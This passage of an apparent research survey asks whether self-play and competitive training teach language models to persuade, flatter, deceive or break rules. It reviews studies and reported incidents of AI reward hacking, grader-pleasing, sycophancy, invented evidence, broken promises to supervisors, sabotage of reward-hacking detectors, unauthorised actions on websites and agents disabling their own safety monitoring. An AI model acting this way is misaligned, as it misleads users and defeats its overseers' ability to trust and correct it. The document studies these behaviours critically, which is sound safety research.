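Model size probably contributed to that failure, since splitting a claim into sensible parts is difficult for a small model. But size can't explain everything, because Arnesen and colleagues' debater had only 8 billion parameters and did learn, though in a simpler game with assigned sides. Separating the effects of the model and the protocol would require training a much larger model on prover-estimator debate.

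Kenton and colleagues think their results differ from those of Wells and colleagues mainly because the tasks left different amounts of room for improvement. Before training, the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions to them. Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by allowing only 768 tokens a turn. A critic that reads mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so harsh and baseless attacks may be the easiest thing left to learn. The DeepMind model still had a lot to learn in both roles. This explanation remains a guess because neither team has repeated its experiment with harder or easier problems, and the two experiments also used different models, judges and length limits.

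As in the dispute over fixed critics, the training method matters because reinforcement learning can build up behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, including both better solutions and better tricks. Choosing among existing samples produces less of both. Results from selection are therefore equally weak evidence that a trained critic would be useless and that it would be safe.

Nearly all of these tasks had answers that the researchers could check, so they could tell that impersonating the judge was a trick and that accuracy was falling while reward rose. Checkable answers also make the judge's job easier than it would be for an essay or a research plan, where a persuasive argument may be harder to tell from a sound one. Kenton and colleagues want to try such tasks next, and suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of known answers. This would reveal tricks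 that fool only the weaker judge, but would miss any that also fool the stronger model.

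## Do these contests teach models to persuade and flatter?

Most of the tricks that models learned in the debate experiments worked on another model judging mathematics or a story. Winning over a voter, or telling a customer what they want to hear, is a different skill, and most research on it involves no opponent. The evidence comes from three settings, which differ in how closely they resemble self-play:

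- Self-play proper, where strategies improve by beating rivals that are improving too.
- Competition for an audience, where a model learns which of two messages an audience prefers, but neither message can answer the other.
- Training on approval, where a model learns from an evaluator's reaction and has no rival.

Of the three settings, only self-play rewards an opponent for exposing flattery or a false claim, so a harm that appears in the other two might not appear in self-play.

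### Debate strategies that evolve by winning

The debate experiments are self-play in the strict sense, and in some of them critics learned to bluff when the judge was weak. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) studied styles of persuasion more directly in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They kept a model's weights fixed and evolved its instructions, starting with 35 debating strategies in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Copies of the model debated questions about stories that the judge, also a language model, could not read. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the half of the strategies with the lowest Elo ratings and had a language model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

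In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, rational strategies led for most of it, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The ratings depended only on convincing the judge, so a misleading argument that worked counted as much as a sound one. In another run, however, higher-rated strategies also led the judge to the right answer more often (correlation 0.89).

Neither finding is very secure. The deceptive strategies led only briefly, in a single example, and "deceptive" describes their instructions, not how many false statements they produced. The correlation comes from a run with only ten questions, and it includes a family of strategies that the researchers deliberately kept bad by discarding the best ones. A few very bad debaters can produce a high correlation even if the good ones hardly differ. The researchers also measured accuracy with both debaters using the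 same strategy, so the result doesn't show how accurate a judge is when a deceptive debater faces an honest one.

For a more useful comparison within the study, Reedi and colleagues also evolved strategies that worked in pairs and scored points for leading the judge to the right answer. On new questions, the strategies selected for winning did at least as well as these. Pressure to persuade therefore did not reduce accuracy here, although training that changes the model itself might have a different effect.

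### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated customers, voters and readers. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each with its own biography.

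For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Each character wrote its thoughts about both and chose one. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the message most characters chose and the reasoning that led to it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' thoughts. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content such as misdescribed products and invented facts.

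Their summary reports these pairs of results:

- 6.3 per cent more sales, with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing
- a 4.9 per cent gain in votes, with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric
- 7.5 per cent more engagement on social media, with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more promotion of harmful behaviour

The harms appeared even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. But the two halves of each pair use different scales. "6.3 per cent more sales" means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be a tie. The rises in harm are relative:

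relative increase = (rate after − rate before) ÷ rate before

Deceptive marketing rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, a 14 per cent increase but only about three more pitches in 1,024. Disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of social media posts, or about 32 more posts. Populist rhetoric rose by only 12.5 per cent, but this meant about 34 more messages because more than a quarter of the campaign statements were already populist.

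In the sales and election pairs, the gain also comes from one trained model and the harm from another. The pattern is less consistent when both figures come from the same model.

| Task | Model and method | Win rate against untrained version | Rate of harmful content | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28 → 2.41% | +5.7% |
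| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28 → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91 → 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70 → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08 → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66 → 4.79% | +188.6% |
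| Social media, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78 → 5.53% | −28.9% |

Qwen misrepresented products more often without selling noticeably more, while Llama's posts became more popular and less false. The evidence for the 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is also weak, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and twice flagged exactly the same share before and after training.

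El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education and income instead of by biographies. The evidence on sales was stronger than in the first experiment. Llama's misrepresentation under text feedback rose from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent, with an increase in all three checks. Populist rhetoric rose again. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The study therefore supports its claims about populism and misrepresentation in sales better than those about disinformation.

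Simulated customers may not behave like real ones. El and Zou tested this for sales, and people chose the trained Llama model's descriptions in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. This closely matches the simulation, but it shows only that the pitches appealed to people. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A real buyer could return the watch and leave a bad review if the case was made of something else, but the simulated customers never received a product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims.

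The rival in training was only a second message from the same model, and the setup allowed no objection to the claim about silicone. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when sellers compete but cannot criticise one another.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar drift among agents that revise their own strategies while bidding for work. One agent won no bids at first, then began to win by deception, although its abilities had not changed. Agents drifted toward deception even where honest strategies could succeed. A strategy like this works only while clients choose between promises they cannot check.

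### Approval without an opponent

A model can learn to mislead people without an opponent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They trained the first using reward models based on human judgments. They rewarded the second for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

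People then had three minutes to judge each of the models' answers and ten to judge each program. Once the models had been trained, people approved 6 to 9 per cent more of the answers, depending on the reward model, and 14 per cent more of the programs, but the work was correct hardly more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with the other. The question-answering model had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

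The human checkers worked under time limits and might have caught more with an hour to spare. The programming reward was also designed to resemble a hurried person's checks. So the experiment shows how a model learns to exploit a weakness that the reward and the checkers share, but the size of the effect would depend on how careful the checkers are.

A related fault appeared in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier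 statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users went well, and the company gave that result more weight than the testers' concerns. The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, the episode is the clearest case of approval training going wrong in a widely used product, although it involved no self-play.

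A model can also learn to please an automatic grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that aims to help and a model that aims for a high score will behave alike as long as the grader rewards helpful work. To tell them apart, the researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences.

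In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then faced a task that it could complete only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Even without the documents, the late version broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time, so the main change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. That belief made the model keep its word, which suggests that its honesty depended on the reward it expected.

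Højmark and colleagues also ran coding tests in which the grader supposedly preferred one harmless style and users another, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, later versions of the model followed the grader more, and beliefs about other authorities made little difference. The rise was clear on some tests but small or uncertain on others. The model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and had no opponent, so competition can't explain the trend. Following a hidden grader against a user's wishes is different from flattering the user, but both behaviours put an evaluator's approval ahead of the intended task.

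### Training models to persuade

Some researchers deliberately train models to persuade, usually with a simulated listener. *ToMAP* (2025) rewards a model for how far each argument shifts the listener's attitude. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives rewards at each turn from a frozen listener's internal probabilities. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on one listener also became better at persuading two others, so it had learned more than the first listener's quirks. These listeners do not learn and get no reward for resisting, so the method is training on approval rather than self-play.

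*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how talking with AI models changed people's political views. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The researchers also checked the accuracy of about 467,000 claims the models made.

One of their methods used a reward model trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Instructing models to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it also reduced accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this strategy,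 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise.

The likely reason is that making more claims persuades people, and models make more mistakes when they make more claims. In the most persuasive combinations, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent (about 6.6) were inaccurate. The average over all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0 per cent (about 0.9) were inaccurate. But inaccuracy itself did not seem to help, because a model told to invent information made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

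Training the open models to imitate earlier successful conversations did not have this effect. It made their claims 4.89 points more accurate but no more persuasive. The trade-off therefore arose when a method made the models more persuasive, and it arose without self-play.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people, including the best performers from a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win cash prizes. The models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, a model raised more than three times as much in charitable donations as professional canvassers, after subtracting what people gave following an unrelated conversation.

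Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap closed when the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing errors, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

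Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' influence had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

These models were publicly available systems following written instructions, with no special training for persuasion, by self-play or otherwise. Self-play is therefore not necessary for a model to persuade better than expert humans, at least in text. The conversations also resembled consultancy more than debate, because each listener heard from one persuader, with nobody to dispute what it said.

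### When debating models give in to each other

An opponent can expose a mistake only if it keeps disagreeing. Many systems called "multi-agent debate" show several models one another's answers and let them revise, but don't give them opposing rewards. Sycophancy between the models can end these discussions too early.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measured sycophancy between models with a disagreement collapse rate. This is the share of questions on which the models failed to end in unanimous agreement on the right answer, out of those where they began by disagreeing and at least one was right. For two copies of Llama 3.3 70B answering commonsense questions, the rate was 86 per cent. The pair scored 83.7 per cent overall, slightly below the 85.0 per cent that one copy scored alone. The rate also counts pairs that never agreed, so not every collapse is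 sycophancy.

Larger and more varied groups sometimes did better. A group of two copies of Qwen3-32B and one of Llama scored 73.0 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best single model. Yao and colleagues then varied the models' instructions from "troublemaker" (think independently) to "peacemaker" (seek harmony). Without a judge, groups of only strong peacemakers did worst, and groups that mixed the two did best. When there was a judge, changing how agreeable it was made little difference.

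Smaller models can readily adopt the majority's answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of the same model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, discuss difficult mathematics and science questions. In the worst case, models switched to the majority's answer 85.5 per cent of the time. The rate was high even when each model saw only two other answers. Discussion was no more accurate than having each model reconsider its own answer without seeing the others, and it used between two and three and a half times as many tokens.

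Promising models a reward for being right doesn't necessarily help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), researchers told models to maximise a score based on correctness, but didn't train them on it. The models abandoned right answers for wrong ones about as often as without the instruction.

Changing an answer is not always sycophancy, however. Disagreement from nine copies can be a good reason for a model to revise its answer. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), giving in and self-correction look like a single tendency when a model has no room to finish its reasoning, but self-correction is the larger effect when it has enough. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited replies on the mathematics questions to 350 tokens and cut the explanations that models read from each other to about 140 tokens, so their results may overstate sycophancy.

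All these models were following instructions, and none was trained on the outcome of the discussion. The studies therefore show that models are already sycophantic when they enter a debate, but not that debating makes them so. They also suggest that a second model won't reliably disagree on its own, which is a reason to assign sides or reward a critic for winning.

### Could an opponent expose flattery?

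A contest could also reduce flattery, because a rival can win by pointing it out. In Shapira and colleagues' idealised example, one extra unit of reward for agreeing with a false belief raised the rate of agreement from 50 to 73 per cent. If a critic's objection halved that advantage, the odds of agreement would be multiplied by e^0.5 instead of e, and the rate would still rise, to 62 per cent. If the objection made agreement worth one unit less than correction, the rate would fall to 27 per cent. A critic therefore reduces flattery only if it makes correction more rewarding than agreement.

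Whether competition between an answerer and a critic discourages flattery depends on the judge. A judge who wants to be right may turn against an answer after learning that it was only flattering. But a user who holds a false belief and also decides the winner may prefer to hear it confirmed. The critic would then get more reward by flattering the user too, perhaps by accusing an honest answerer of being disrespectful, and competition would make both players more sycophantic.

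The closest evidence comes from experiments that trained models with the same judge, both with and without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters learned to quote more evidence, while their consultants, who had no opponent, learned to quote less. Kenton and colleagues' answerer stopped faking approval once it faced a critic. These results favour the hypothesis, but the critic's bluffing before the weakened judge counts against it. The evidence is also indirect, because none of these judges had a personal belief that a debater could flatter. An opponent may affect sycophancy towards a user differently from the kinds of manipulation tested in these experiments.

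A direct test would start with users who state opinions, some right and some wrong. Researchers would train copies of one model with the same judge, half with a critic and half without, and then measure how often each copy wrongly gives in to new users. They would also need to count how often it accepts a valid correction, as *Room to Reconsider* recommends, because a model that never changes its answer would otherwise get a perfect score. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

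The test should also include a simpler alternative. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) reduced sycophancy in five models by splitting the reward into separate parts for resisting pressure, following the evidence, staying consistent, avoiding needless agreement and being correct. One form of sycophancy that the training had not covered fell by up to 17 points. Their method doesn't use a learning opponent, so a critic would have to outperform it to justify the extra cost and instability of a two-player game.

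Research on persuasion still lacks an experiment in which two AIs argue opposite sides of an issue to the same person. If both can produce dozens of claims in a few minutes, neither has an advantage in speed. The listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study could hardly tell true claims from false ones on their own. A rival AI that pointed out the false claims might help them, or it might just double the number of claims they had to sort through.

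## Do they produce agents that deceive or break rules?

An agent that acts for itself can do harm without persuading anyone. Agentic hazards are harmful behaviours by a system that acts over many steps, such as deceiving others or exploiting flaws in its environment. Competition between agents has clearly led them to exploit flaws, but the evidence that it leads to deception is more disputed.

### Hide-and-seek

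*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes two teams, hiders and seekers, trained by self-play in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 96 of a game's 240 steps, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could lock an object in place so that only their own team could unlock it. They learned to use the objects even though they earned nothing for touching them.

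| Games played (approximate) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Both | Running away and chasing |
| 25 million | Hiders | Building shelters from boxes and locking them |
| 100 million | Seekers | Using ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders | Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| 380 million | Seekers | "Surfing" to the shelter on top of a box |
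| Later | Hiders | Locking every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps. But the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves even when they were off the ground, and a box moved with the agent gripping it. Agents also exploited other errors in the physics, and some hiders ran out of the arena behind a shield of boxes.

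The agents exploited a flaw in the simulated world without getting round the scoring rule, which was exact. An exact check of who wins therefore doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation. Competition made the flaw useful to the seekers, who had little use for surfing while they could still move the ramps. But agents trained without an opponent can exploit flaws too, so self-play was one of several possible sources of pressure to do so.

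The agents' skills did not transfer easily. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five other tasks in the same simulated world. The agents did slightly better than two comparison groups on three of the tasks, but on a shelter-building task they learned a little more slowly than a network trained from scratch, even though hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games.

### CICERO and the question of honesty

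Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and no promise is binding. Meta presented its agent CICERO in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy…* (2022). CICERO played 40 games online against people, scored more than twice their average, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

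CICERO had a planner and a language model. The planner improved through self-play, with a penalty for straying from moves people would make. Meta's team included the penalty because self-play in a game that needs cooperation can settle on conventions that human partners don't share. The language model learned from messages in about 40,000 human games. Before each message, the planner chose moves for CICERO and the recipient, and the language model wrote a message to fit them. The messages were therefore supposed to reflect what CICERO intended at the time, and Meta's team described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful".

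*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputed this using CICERO's game records. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to trick England. It promised to support England if anyone invaded the North Sea, then told Germany that England believed it. In another, an outage took CICERO offline for ten minutes, and it later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

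Both accounts can be partly right. CICERO kept revising its plans, so it could make a promise that matched its current plan and break it when a better move appeared. This explains many betrayals, but not the North Sea promise, because CICERO had agreed on the trick before making it. Park and colleagues picked striking examples and did not measure how often CICERO lied. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between CICERO and people. CICERO consistently outplayed its human opponents but struggled with deception and persuasion, so it seems to have won mainly through tactics.

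CICERO's planner learned through self-play which moves win territory, and its reward included nothing for keeping promises. Its language model learned from human messages, which include excuses and lies. CICERO shows that requiring messages to match current plans doesn't stop an agent from breaking promises if its planner can change those plans later. It doesn't show a model learning to lie through self-play, because Meta did not train the language model by trial and error to write messages that win.

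### The "uh-oh moment"

Absolute Zero trains a model on programming tasks that the model sets itself. In a widely quoted passage of reasoning about one task, the version based on Llama-3.1-8B described its aim as outsmarting intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They say alarming text like this appeared "occasionally" and mention "several instances", but they give no rate in their main account.

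The context makes the text less surprising. The model was acting as problem-setter and planning a program whose output other models would struggle to predict. A setter gets more reward when the solver usually fails, so wanting to outsmart the solver is close to its assigned job. Contempt for people is not part of that job, and the reward didn't require it. Python scored the tasks and answers, and other checks covered the format, so training would have made such remarks more common only if they happened to accompany successful responses.

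Rare text is also likely to turn up by chance in a long run. Training used 384 responses per step, or about 77,000 over 200 steps. If the untrained model wrote something like this once in 20,000 responses, it would appear about four times on average even if training had no effect.

To show that self-play caused the alarming responses, researchers would have to give the same prompts to three versions of Llama and count such responses from each: the untrained model, one trained on human-written problems, and one trained on self-set problems. Zhao and colleagues compared the three versions' scores in coding and mathematics, but did not report how many alarming responses each gave. They still conclude, reasonably, that systems like theirs need human oversight.

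### Training in games of hidden roles

Some games reward deception directly. In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon, a few players secretly belong to a hostile side and try to mislead the rest, who try to identify them through discussion and votes. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on such games.

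In the first experiments, the model controlled one player, on either the honest or the hostile side, and received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. The other players were language models that did not learn, so this was not self-play. Training on wins alone was unreliable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. A single result at the end of a long game gives a model little information about which of its statements helped.

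Training on narrower skills worked better. One 7-billion-parameter model was rewarded for identifying each player's side in Avalon from the public record, and its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. Models also learned to steer votes when the reward directly measured their effect on votes. In a later version, Zhang and colleagues trained all the players on one side together and rewarded both skills. Human raters found the resulting behaviour more strategic and persuasive. Some of the results are provisional, because one curve is a placeholder for an unfinished run.

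Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to play a game based on Among Us, in which a crew has to find an impostor. Rewarding crew members for messages that influenced what the others believed doubled the crew's win rate compared with standard reinforcement learning. The crew learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, so in this case they mainly learned to expose a liar.

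Neither study shows that deception carried over to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured play within the games and people's opinions of it. A model that has learned to hide its role in Werewolf may be better at deceiving a user, but that doesn't make it more inclined to do so.

Bluffing also occurs in experiments that researchers designed to teach reasoning. SPIRAL improved mathematics scores by training models on Kuhn poker, in which two players each receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king and put one chip in the pot. Suppose the first player has the queen and checks, meaning that they don't bet. The second player always bets one more chip with the king, and bets with the jack a fraction b of the time. If the first player folds, they lose 1. If they call, they win 2 against the jack and lose 2 against the king, so their average result is

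(2b − 2) ÷ (b + 1)

This equals −1 when b is one-third. The first player does better by always folding the queen if the second player bluffs less often than that, and by always calling if the second player bluffs more often. At equilibrium, the second player therefore bets with the worst card one time in three. SPIRAL did not test the models' honesty afterwards, so it is unknown whether the bluffing transferred along with the reasoning.

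### Planting bugs as a skill

Self-play SWE-RL trains a model to damage working software and weaken the tests that would reveal the damage, then to repair it. The same skills could help someone sabotage a project. Wei and colleagues describe the bugs as "increasingly complex", which makes them better repair practice but would also make them more useful to a saboteur.

A real saboteur wants bugs that are hard to notice, but this training rewards the setter for bugs that are hard to fix, because the original tests must detect each bug and the solver has those tests. Wei and colleagues' benchmarks measured only repair, so they don't show that the model became a better saboteur.

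The dual-use concern is still reasonable because both roles share one set of weights, so a developer who releases the repairer also releases the bug-planter. Researchers could measure the model's ability to hide bugs by asking it, before and after training, to conceal a flaw from a reviewer who does not have the tests. They could measure its inclination to plant bugs by giving it ordinary programming work and checking whether it ever does so without being asked. The published results cover neither ability nor inclination.

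### From reward hacking to wider misconduct

Self-play may also pose an indirect risk because it creates opportunities for reward hacking, and a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may begin to misbehave elsewhere.

Experiments in earlier sections support the claim that self-play can lead to reward hacking. A setter rewarded for useful theorems resubmitted old ones under new names, and critics bluffed when the judge was weak. But ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models trained on four games with deliberate loopholes, including one where the model could tamper with its reward and one where it evaluated itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Self-play adds a danger because a setter can create tasks with new loopholes. It can also help prevent reward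 hacking. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the presence of a critic stopped the answerer from faking approval.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), provides the best evidence that cheating can spread to other behaviour. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program early with a signal that the tests had passed.

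As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well there, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

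One remedy was to state in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This suggests that cheating led to more misconduct elsewhere when the model treated it as wrong.

If that explanation is right, many self-play tricks would not spread in this way. A hide-and-seek agent has no concept of cheating, and a setter that proposes a renamed theorem may not represent this as breaking a rule. An answerer that invents a judge's approval is closer to Anthropic's case. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not use self-play, and nobody seems to have repeated their tests on a model that learned its tricks from an opponent or from tasks it set itself.

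Good behaviour may also generalise. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of measures, including in areas the training had not covered. How a self-play loop affects general conduct may therefore depend on what the loop rewards.

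### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. A well-known boat-racing program hacked its reward by learning to spin in circles collecting points, but it had no concept of reward and so could not seek it. A model that avoided cheating on a test only because it expected the grader to notice would be seeking reward without hacking it.

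Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose training allows 10,000 practice attempts. If they all use one task, every attempt can reinforce a trick specific to that task. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, only 100 attempts can reinforce each task's trick, but all 10,000 could still reinforce a habit that helps on every task, such as working out what the grader rewards.

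An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, explores a similar idea with a simplified model. Each attempt either involves reward-seeking or does not, and each approach improves with use. In simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to dominate by the end. The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that skill at it transfers between environments at least as well as other skills do. The post acknowledges that several of the model's other simplifications are unrealistic. A reader pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well too, so varied training should favour many harmless skills along with reward-seeking.

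Measurements of real models are mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though one negative result on a different model doesn't refute the original finding. Neither model's training was described as self-play.

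It is also unclear whether self-set tasks vary in the way that would favour reward-seeking. Absolute Zero can generate endless programs, but its tasks take only three forms, and Python checks them all. Skill at tracing a program helps with most of them, so a model has little to gain from reasoning about the grader. Most of R-Zero's later questions were old ones reworded. On this argument, ordinary training across many kinds of work could favour reward-seeking more than these loops do.

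Loops with a fallible judge may be more dangerous. A trick that fools the judge on one question may work on many others, as Kenton and colleagues' results suggest. But a model can learn this kind of judge hacking without reasoning about its reward. An experiment could separate judge hacking from reward-seeking by keeping the amount of training fixed, varying the number of task types and judges, and testing for reward-seeking at the end.

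### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another after training. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

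Vaid studied how agents influence one another when they work together, not what they learn from self-play training. Teammates also have less reason to expose cheating than opponents in a zero-sum game. The result is most relevant to self-play in which copies of an agent cooperate or reuse one another's work, because training on cheating that the copies accept could make a temporary habit permanent. The experiments did not test whether this happens.

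### Incidents outside the laboratory

No publicly reported incident involving an AI agent appears to have been traced to self-play, though companies have disclosed many incidents. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites without authorisation, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

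These reports don't rule out self-play as a contributing cause. Developers publish few details of how they train their leading models, and a record of what an agent did rarely shows which stage of training caused the behavior. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring. To identify self-play as the cause, a developer would need to train otherwise similar models with and without it, then compare their behavior in the same situation.
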